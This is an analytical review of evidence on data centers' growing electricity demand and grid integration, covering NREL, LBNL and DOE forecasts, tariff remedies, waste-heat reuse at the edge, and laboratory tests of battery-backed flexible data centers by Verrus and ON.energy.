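The high case is best read as a stress test, because its demand is hard to believe, at least for the early years. Lavin's chart appears to put demand 400 TWh a year above the baseline by 2026 and 700 TWh above it by 2030. Adding 400 TWh to LBNL's 192 TWh for 2024 would triple data centers' consumption in two years, even if the baseline contained no growth. LBNL expects only 464 TWh by 2028. The 2030 figure is less extreme, but S&P Global's 85 GW of requested load would have to run at 94% of full power all year to use 700 TWh. The high case may also count other new loads.

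The policies in Lavin's baseline are also out of date. The baseline follows NREL's 2024 Standard Scenarios, which include the laws in force in August 2024, among them the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits and federal carbon standards for power plants. A 2025 law has since cut the credits short, and the Trump administration moved to repeal the carbon standards. A new model run would probably show less wind and solar being built. The Standard Scenarios also allow no unannounced transmission investment within regions until 2032, so a comparison that ends in 2030 is weak evidence about which new lines data centers need.

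*Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, changes some of these assumptions. It models different rates of data-center growth under the shortened tax credits, under restored credits, and with a national limit on power-plant emissions. It also includes a case with no data-center growth, which makes it possible to separate the effect of data centers from other changes by 2050.

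In their middle case, Clemmer and colleagues project that data centers will use 11.6% of US electricity in 2030, close to LBNL's 11.8%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two figures were independent, because the projection draws on LBNL's efficiency estimates and on a review of existing forecasts. For recently announced projects in six states, they assumed that developers would build half the capacity, the same rate NREL uses for planned projects. They took that rate from other forecasts rather than from a record of completed projects.

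Clemmer and colleagues' version of ReEDS divides the country into 134 areas and a year into 33 representative days, each split into three-hour blocks. This is far too coarse to find an overloaded substation. They also divided demand among the areas by population, although developers often build large data centers where few people live. reVeal could improve this step by assigning the demand to plausible sites.

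### The risk of shortages

ReEDS adds plants until supply meets demand, so its results do not show how likely shortages are if construction falls behind. The Department of Energy (DOE) addressed that question in its July 2025 reliability report, using data and models NREL supplied under the April executive order. DOE concluded that the risk of outages could be 100 times higher by 2030 if 104 GW of plants closed as scheduled and too little dependable capacity replaced them.

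The hundredfold increase depends heavily on DOE's assumptions about plant closures and construction. DOE counted new plants only if they were already far along in development, but utilities that expect a shortage can delay closures or order more capacity. JLARC expects Virginia's utilities to delay closures where the law allows, and to make new data centers wait until there is enough power. The increase is therefore better read as a warning about inaction than as a forecast. NREL's part in the work does not mean it shares DOE's assumptions.

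Lavin's slides outline a plan for further work of this kind, in which NREL would take the industry's existing reliability models, update their assumptions about large loads, and rerun them with open-source tools. Lavin promised only "directional" results, which would show whether the risk rises or falls in each scenario.

### When the expected load never arrives

Utilities can also build too much. Lavin outlines a ReEDS run in which the model builds for expected growth that does not occur, to calculate the cost of the unneeded equipment. The slides mark the results as illustrative only, so the run is useful as a method but not as an estimate of what customers might lose.

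Suppose a utility builds plants for data centers at a cost of $500 million a year, and the data centers use only 60% of the power they planned to. If they pay only for what they use, other customers or the utility's owners must cover the remaining $200 million a year. JLARC describes a proposal by the utility AEP Ohio to charge data centers above 25 MW for at least 85% of the energy they expect to need, for at least 12 years. In the example, that would reduce the shortfall to $75 million a year. Some risk would remain because utilities usually recover the cost of plants and lines over 20 to 40 years.

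Lavin groups the possible remedies as "Hedge, Align, Match". Hedging means designing tariffs, the terms on which utilities sell power, so that large customers pay the costs they add. A tariff can require minimum payments, and it can also reward a data center for storing energy or cutting its demand. Tariffs protect other customers, but minimum payments do not get new power lines built sooner.

Aligning means speeding up supply to keep pace with data-center construction. Utilities can offer provisional connections or get more out of existing lines. Dynamic line ratings, for instance, raise a line's limit when cold air or wind cools it. BeBeez reports gains of up to 40%, but also that all six regional grid operators outside Texas expected to miss a July 2025 federal deadline for weather-based ratings. New York's operator had postponed its work to late 2028. NREL has preliminary hourly ratings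 for lines across the country, but Lavin leaves open whether they would free up useful capacity for large loads. Because the extra capacity depends on the weather, it may not be available on hot, still afternoons, when data centers also need power.

Matching means locating a large load beside a power plant that is contracted to supply it. This can shorten the wait for transmission, but the developer still has to find or build the plant.

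Lavin planned to compare the options by speed, cost and missing data. The one example in the slides rates advanced conductors and similar technologies as fast and medium-cost, without numbers. *Beyond the Bottleneck* (2026) announces a later Berkeley Lab report with a longer list of more than 40 ways to connect large loads faster. These cover forecasting and resource planning as well as the connection process.

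### Making room for edge data centers

Garg and colleagues propose another way to avoid a grid upgrade, which is to reduce the demand of nearby buildings. They argue in a white paper that this will matter more as AI moves from training to inference. They cite a forecast by Infrastructure Masons, an industry body, that inference will grow from about 10% of AI workloads to 90% by 2030. The forecast counts workloads, not the power they use. Companies can also run inference in large, distant data centers instead of small local ones, because a signal can cross the country and back in under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for many uses of a chatbot.

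The white paper works through an example with a feeder and a substation, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements from a real network. The last row is an added check that leaves out waste heat.

| | Feeder | Substation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity | 40 MW | 100 MW |
| Headroom at the start | 8 MW | 15 MW |
| Gain from efficient buildings | 2 MW | 5 MW |
| Gain from flexible building loads | 4 MW | 5 MW |
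| Gain from waste heat | 4 MW | 5 MW |
| New headroom | 18 MW | 30 MW |
| Data center's request | 15 MW | 30 MW |
| New headroom without waste heat | 14 MW | 25 MW |

On the feeder, the three measures together make room for the 15 MW data center with 3 MW to spare. But waste heat frees capacity only when it replaces electric heating. If the feeder's peak comes on a hot afternoon, there is little heating to replace, and the feeder is 1 MW short. Garg and colleagues count the full 4 MW from waste heat, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the benefit varies by season and time of day.

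The text of the white paper gives the substation's headroom with waste heat as 35 MW, but the figures in the table add up to 30 MW, exactly the size of the request, which leaves no margin. If the substation supplies the feeder in the example, the two data centers together would need 45 MW.

The savings are also ambitious, since 10 MW is 31% of the feeder's existing 32 MW peak. Efficiency and flexible loads account for 6 MW, or 19% of the peak. Garg and colleagues report that such measures can cut a typical building's peak by 15% to 30%, so most buildings on the feeder would have to take part. A utility would have to be confident that they would respond every time, because the data center's demand would be permanent.

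In a 2026 follow-up, *Integrating Data Centers at the Edge*, Garg, Long and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated feeder in the San Francisco area with a 16 MW limit and an existing peak of about 11 MW. Adding a 10 MW and a 1 MW data center, with load profiles from the simulation tool DIPLOEE, raised the peak to 16.5 MW. Adjusting thermostats and dimming lights reduced the peak by only 0.2 MW, leaving it above the limit.

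Adding waste heat increased the reduction to between 1.6 and 4.4 MW. The higher figure assumes the heat replaces electric resistance heaters, which turn each unit of electricity into one unit of heat. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so replacing its output saves only a third as much electricity. The buildings could not use 77% of the year's recoverable heat, because they often needed little heating when it was available.

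Two features of the San Francisco case favor the proposal. All the modeled buildings use electric heating, and the feeder's highest loads occur in February and March. The two data centers run at only 60% and 80% of their rated capacity. If both ran at full power during the existing peak, demand could reach 22 MW, and the measures would have to remove 6 MW instead of 0.5 MW.

Using waste heat also requires pipes, heat pumps and customers who agree to take it. Garg, Long and colleagues leave the cost and construction time of these heat networks to further research. A network will not shorten the data center's wait if it takes as long to build as a new transformer takes to arrive.

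## Testing flexible data centers and on-site power

A data center can also make itself easier to connect to the grid by drawing less from it at critical times or by generating power on site. NREL has tested equipment and software for this on ARIES, often with the companies that sell them. Each test used a simulator to reproduce a data center's power draw instead of running real AI servers.

| Test | Real equipment | Simulated | Kind of flexibility | Public results |
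|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verrus, 2025 | Control computer | 70 MW data center, batteries, generators and grid | Curtailment, and backup in an outage | Report with control algorithms and graphs |
| Verrus, 2026 | Control computer | Data center, batteries and repeated voltage dips | Ride-through | Short report with graphs |
| ON.energy, 2025–26 | 3.2 MW backup power supply | Grid and AI load | Smoothing and ride-through | Slides, company press release and white paper |
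| On-site generation, published 2026 | 2.5 MVA generator, 1 MW battery, fuel cell | Data center | Smoothing, and reserve power | Slides, video and a news feature |

### Verrus and its batteries

Verrus designs data centers that use large batteries for backup power. It is a venture of Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, a spinout of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Latitude Media's *Verrus successfully demos its flexible data center technology*. Vaidhynathan, Prabakar and colleagues (2025), in *Vulcan Test Platform*, connected the company's controller to a simulated 70 MW site. The simulator calculated voltages and currents in real time and sent them to the controller, whose commands then changed the simulation. The site had 18 batteries with a combined output of 81 MW and a capacity of 324 megawatt-hours (MWh), as well as enough diesel generators to carry the full load.

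In the curtailment test, the simulated utility asked for 35 MW of relief. The batteries reached that output within five seconds, reducing the site's draw from the grid by the same amount without changing its computing load. The batteries then recharged at 15 MW, which raised the site's draw above its normal level. A utility would have to be sure the peak had passed before allowing the batteries to recharge.

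The researchers shortened the event from the intended 4 to 8 hours to about half an hour, so the test says little about endurance. The report's figures allow a rough check. The controller charges the batteries to 80% and stops using them at 15%, which leaves

324 MWh × (0.80 − 0.15) = about 211 MWh.

The batteries could supply 35 MW for six hours, enough for a four-hour event but not an eight-hour one. After four hours, about 71 MWh would remain. If the grid then failed, the batteries could carry a 45 MW load for just over an hour and a half before the diesel generators had to start.

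A second scenario simulated a long outage. The controller disconnected the site and switched it to batteries in under 30 seconds, while small backup supplies powered the computing equipment and the cooling restarted. The batteries then fell from 50% to 15% charge in about three minutes at roughly 35 MW. They delivered less than 2 MWh in that time, but 35% of their stated capacity would be 113 MWh, so the simulation evidently sped up the discharge. The scenario tested whether the controller took the right steps in the right order, and did not include equipment failures. The computing load came from Google records published in 2020, which are a poor guide to how the load swings during AI training.

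Verrus and NREL later simulated ride-through, in which a data center stays connected to the grid during a disturbance. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) recreates an event of July 10, 2024, when a lightning strike in northern Virginia led about 1,500 MW of data centers to disconnect. Many sites have protection that switches them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and keeps them there until someone resets it. The Verrus controller instead responds to the depth and length of each dip. During a dip, the battery discharges and the site draws less from the grid. When the voltage recovers, the battery charges, drawing grid power in place of the servers until the backup supplies return the servers to the grid. In the simulation, the site's draw returned to its earlier level within 100 milliseconds.

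That result addresses the main danger in the Virginia event, which was the sudden loss of demand after the fault had cleared. However, the simulation appears to have imposed a fixed pattern of dips. If so, it could not show how much the site's response would help the surrounding grid.

The tests support the claim that the control software worked in the reported scenarios. *Could a New Kind of Data Center Give Back to the Grid?* (McDermott-Murphy, 2026), an NREL feature, goes further and concludes that the Verrus design is "ready for the real world". The test results are still useful because software errors are cheaper to find in a laboratory than in the field, where the feature puts the cost of repairs at $50,000 to $100,000 a day. Verrus helped pay for both studies and directed the first. It employed eight of the first study's eleven authors and four of the second's seven. The 70 MW data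 center existed only in the simulator, although Latitude Media refers to 70-megawatt infrastructure at the laboratory and Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers* refers to a 70 MW facility.

### ON.energy and the two grid simulators

The ON.energy test used real power equipment. Slides by Simpson (2026) of ON.energy describe a 3.2 MW backup supply that connects at 13.2 kilovolts, a typical feeder voltage. All the power for the servers passes through it. One converter changes the grid's alternating current to direct current, a second changes it back, and batteries supply or absorb any difference between the power drawn from the grid and the power the servers use. If the servers suddenly draw more, the batteries provide the extra power while the first converter keeps drawing steadily from the grid.

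NREL connected the supply between two grid simulators, rated at 7 and 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of capacity roughly comparable to megawatts). A grid simulator is a large electronic converter that can produce any voltage and frequency researchers program, including faults they could not create on a live grid. It can also draw power in a programmed pattern, like that of an AI data center. One simulator varied the incoming voltage while the other varied the load. A network of electrical coils could imitate a weak grid, in which the voltage shifts noticeably when a load changes.

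Public accounts disagree about which simulator did which job. Baggu says the 7 MVA unit simulated the AI load and the 20 MVA unit simulated the grid, while the company says the reverse. Either unit is large enough for a 3.2 MW device. Both respond within about a millisecond or less, fast enough for the swings in the test, according to *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The disagreement probably doesn't affect the results, but anyone trying to reproduce them would need to know which unit did which job.

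By March 2026 the supply had withstood swings from 30% to 100% of its capacity over intervals of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, according to McDermott-Murphy. Wallen and colleagues report that these swings did not reach the grid side and that the voltage for the AI load stayed within limits. When the simulated load suddenly stopped, the supply reduced its draw from the grid gradually. It also withstood voltage dips, including a complete loss of voltage for 100 milliseconds. The tests included weak-grid conditions, but the slides give no separate result for them.

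ON.energy (2026) compared its results with ride-through rules then proposed in Texas, which would require a data center to stay connected through 150 milliseconds without voltage and one second at 120% of normal voltage. The company reports that its supply exceeded the first requirement, but does not say how long it lasted. In the overvoltage test, the company reports that the supply lasted 12 seconds. It also reports limiting changes in grid draw to 20% a minute during swings of 70%.

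That limit demands more from a battery than smoothing one-second swings does. Suppose a 100 MW site suddenly drops by 70 MW, and its draw from the grid may fall by only 20 MW a minute. The change takes 3.5 minutes, during which the battery must absorb

½ × 70 MW × 3.5/60 hours = about 2 MWh.

The battery therefore needs spare room as well as stored energy. If it is nearly full when the load stops, it cannot absorb the surplus.

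ON.energy refers readers to its white paper for the full data, including recordings from the test. It has a large stake in good results. Chan and Hutzler (2026) announce in *Why Crusoe chose ON.energy’s medium-voltage AI UPS solution* that their company, a data-center developer, is deploying 5 GW of these supplies. They also report that a downed line in northern Virginia in July 2026 led data centers drawing more than 3 GW to disconnect in about 30 seconds. If the 3 GW figure is right, the event was about twice the size of the one in 2024.

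### Generators beside data centers

A data center with its own power plant cannot rely on the wider grid to smooth out swings in its power demand. In a turbine generator, steam or burning gas turns one end of a shaft, while the magnetic pull of the electrical load resists the rotation at the other end. When the load jumps, that pull increases at once, but the driving force does not change until the controls adjust it. The shaft twists and slows slightly, and repeated twisting wears it out. Torque, the twisting force, equals power divided by rotational speed. At 1,800 revolutions a minute, a 1 MW jump adds about 5,300 newton-meters, equivalent to hanging a 540 kg weight from the end of a one-meter lever.

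NREL reproduced this with a 2.5 MVA generator and a battery that could deliver 1 MW for an hour. The 7 MVA simulator stood in for the data center. O'Neil (2026) reports in *Evaluating Mixed Energy Resources To Meet Dynamic Power Demand of Data Centers* that the researchers used measurements from a large US data services provider. They filmed the generator's shaft at 30 frames a second. The shaft normally turned 30 times a second, so it looked still in the video unless its speed changed.

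The battery's control mode appears to have determined whether it absorbed the fluctuations. Baggu shows one run with the battery in "grid-following" mode, in which its electronics track a voltage set by other equipment. In the other run, the battery was in "grid-forming" mode, holding a voltage of its own, and it absorbed the fluctuations. A battery in that mode reacts immediately to a change in load, without waiting for a command. But a 1 MW battery can offset at most a 1 MW rise or fall from the generator's steady output, and the slides do not quantify the swings.

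The researchers also used fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen. NLR's *How To Power a Data Center (Text Version)* describes a simulated generator failure in which the battery and fuel cell temporarily kept the system running. The test site stores enough hydrogen for more than 20 hours at 500 kW, while the battery would last two hours at that output. The published accounts do not separate the fuel cell's contribution from the battery's. They also do not measure how much longer the shaft would last, so readers cannot tell from them whether the reduced wear would pay for the added equipment.

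Baggu calls the machine a natural gas generator, while the video's narrator says it can stand in for gas, nuclear or geothermal power. The basic problem applies to all three, but how much damage it does depends on the turbine and shaft.

In a much smaller project in Cordova, Alaska, the company Greensparc installed a working data center with 170 kW of computing equipment inside a hydroelectric plant, about 20 feet from the generators, where cold meltwater helps cool it. *In Alaska, a Data Center Inside a Power Plant, Inside a Microgrid* (O'Neil, 2026) cites the local utility's estimate that 20% to 25% of its hydropower goes unused each year. The data center can use some of this surplus, but the utility will probably also burn some diesel to power it in winter, when the river is low.

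NREL and three other national laboratories had earlier modeled Cordova's microgrid, a local network that can run independently, but they did not test the data center. The project shows that servers can share a building with generators, but it provides no evidence about smoothing or ride-through. A 100 MW data center would also be nearly 600 times as large as Cordova's, and few hydroelectric stations have that much surplus power.

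### From test bed to full-size site

In May 2026 NREL opened Agora, a test bed for large loads, with funding from DOE and industry. According to NLR's *Agora Large-Load Test Bed*, users can connect equipment to a 2 MW grid simulator and combine it with real-time simulations of a larger facility and grid. They can also test control software, communications, and the order in which a facility switches equipment on and off. Early users include the electrical manufacturer Schneider Electric, the developer Compass Datacenters, and Verrus.

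Two megawatts is 2% of a 100 MW site and 0.4% of a 500 MW site. Tests at this scale are still useful because developers often build large sites from repeated units. If one unit fails to ride through a dip, a hundred copies of it will probably fail too. A successful test is weaker evidence about a full site. A 500 MW site would need at least 157 supplies of the size ON.energy tested, and their electronics could interact with each other or with the grid in ways that don't appear when one unit is tested alone. A small communication delay could also make the units respond at different times.

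NREL uses hardware tests to check computer models. The researchers model one device, compare the model with the real equipment, and then put many copies of the model into a simulation of a large site. This method is sound as long as the model is also accurate outside the tested conditions. An NLR paper on data-center modeling warns that detailed models of large sites need a lot of computing power while simpler ones lose accuracy, and it suggests combining the two.

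In slides for a Texas working group, ON.energy (2026) reported that its system had been approved for use at a site of more than 500 MW, with commissioning to start in the second quarter of 2026. Measurements from that site during a real fault would be much stronger evidence than a test of one 3.2 MW unit.

### How much new demand flexibility could accommodate

If flexible data centers work as intended, utilities may need fewer power plants. Lavin presented a ReEDS run in which customers could cut demand during the most valuable hours. The model built fewer gas turbines and four-hour batteries, which mainly meet peak demand, and ran existing gas plants more. Lavin labeled the results illustrative and not specific to data centers, so they are not an estimate of what flexible data centers would save.

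Researchers at Duke University made a national estimate. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, used nine years of hourly demand from 22 regions covering 95% of the country's peak. They added a constant new load to each region and cut it whenever total demand would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak. The share curtailed is

Σ max(0, existing demand + new load − past peak) / (new load × hours in the year),

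with the sum taken over every hour. If a region's past peak is 100 GW and existing demand is 96 GW, a new load of 10 GW must drop to 4 GW for that hour.

| Share of new load's annual energy curtailed | New load accommodated | Hours with some curtailment, per year | Average length of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

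The main objection is that the calculation ignores limits on transmission lines. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their results as the amount of load that could connect without any network expansion. The first Verrus report nevertheless cites the study as evidence that the grid could take on up to 100 GW without new power plants or major upgrades. The estimate could be too low in one respect, because utilities keep reserves above their past peaks.

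*To Defer or To Shift?* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) simulates flexible data centers on two standard test networks with transmission limits. Flexibility reduced costs by 3% to 21%, depending on the data centers' location and on grid conditions. Delaying computing by more than three hours added little benefit. In some cases flexibility lowered costs but increased the amount of generation worth building, because moving the load made better use of cheaper plants.

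A field trial offers some evidence that AI computing itself can be curtailed. Chen and Zheng cite a 2025 demonstration by Colangelo and colleagues that cut power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand while keeping the AI service within its quality guarantees. Introl attributes the trial, in Phoenix, to Emerald AI, a company backed by Nvidia. A 25% cut would have been enough in about 60% of the curtailment hours in the Duke study. In the other hours, a site would need deeper cuts or its own batteries or generators.

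*Flexible Data Centers*, a December 2025 white paper by the software companies Camus and encoord and a Princeton laboratory, makes the strongest claim about speed. It concludes that a 500 MW data center could reach full operation three to five years sooner if it accepted occasional curtailment and paid for its own generating capacity. Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) studied six possible sites in one utility's territory in the PJM region, using NREL's REopt model to find the least-cost mix of on-site equipment for each.

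The time saving of three to five years comes from the white paper's assumptions, not its models. The paper assumes that construction and a standard connection take two years, and that major transmission upgrades take five to seven. The modeling tested whether a site could operate before the upgrades were ready. In the results, grid power was available more than 99% of the time, but transmission shortages lasted 4 to 16 hours at a stretch. The Verrus batteries, which can supply half of the site's rated power for six hours, could not cover the longest shortages alone.

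### Would everyone's rates fall?

NLR (2026) stated in its announcement of Agora that flexible data centers "can lower electricity rates for everyone", but gave no figures. The argument is that much of the grid is partly idle outside peak hours, so new customers who avoid the peak can share the grid's fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year to sell 100 TWh, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and data centers add 10 TWh. The average falls to about 9.5 cents if serving them costs $500 million a year, but rises to about 10.5 cents if it costs $1.5 billion. Even when the average falls, households benefit only if regulators pass the saving on to them.

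Brancucci and colleagues' figures suggest that flexibility alone would not offset the supply costs that data centers add. They estimate these costs at $764 million per gigawatt of data centers. Occasional curtailment avoids $78 million of this, about 10%. The data center's ordinary energy payments cover $329 million, and requiring it to buy its own generating capacity covers another $326 million. Together, these leave $31 million uncovered, so they nearly eliminate the added supply cost but do not by themselves save other customers money. Fuller use of existing lines might still lower rates, as the white paper argues.

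Much of this evidence comes from organizations that would gain from faster connections. Google funded the white paper and reviewed it before publication, and its contributors included staff from Emerald AI and from Tesla's energy business, which sells batteries. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched a consortium for flexible data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium*). The findings may still be right, but a utility should want its own network study and a binding agreement to curtail before it postpones an upgrade.
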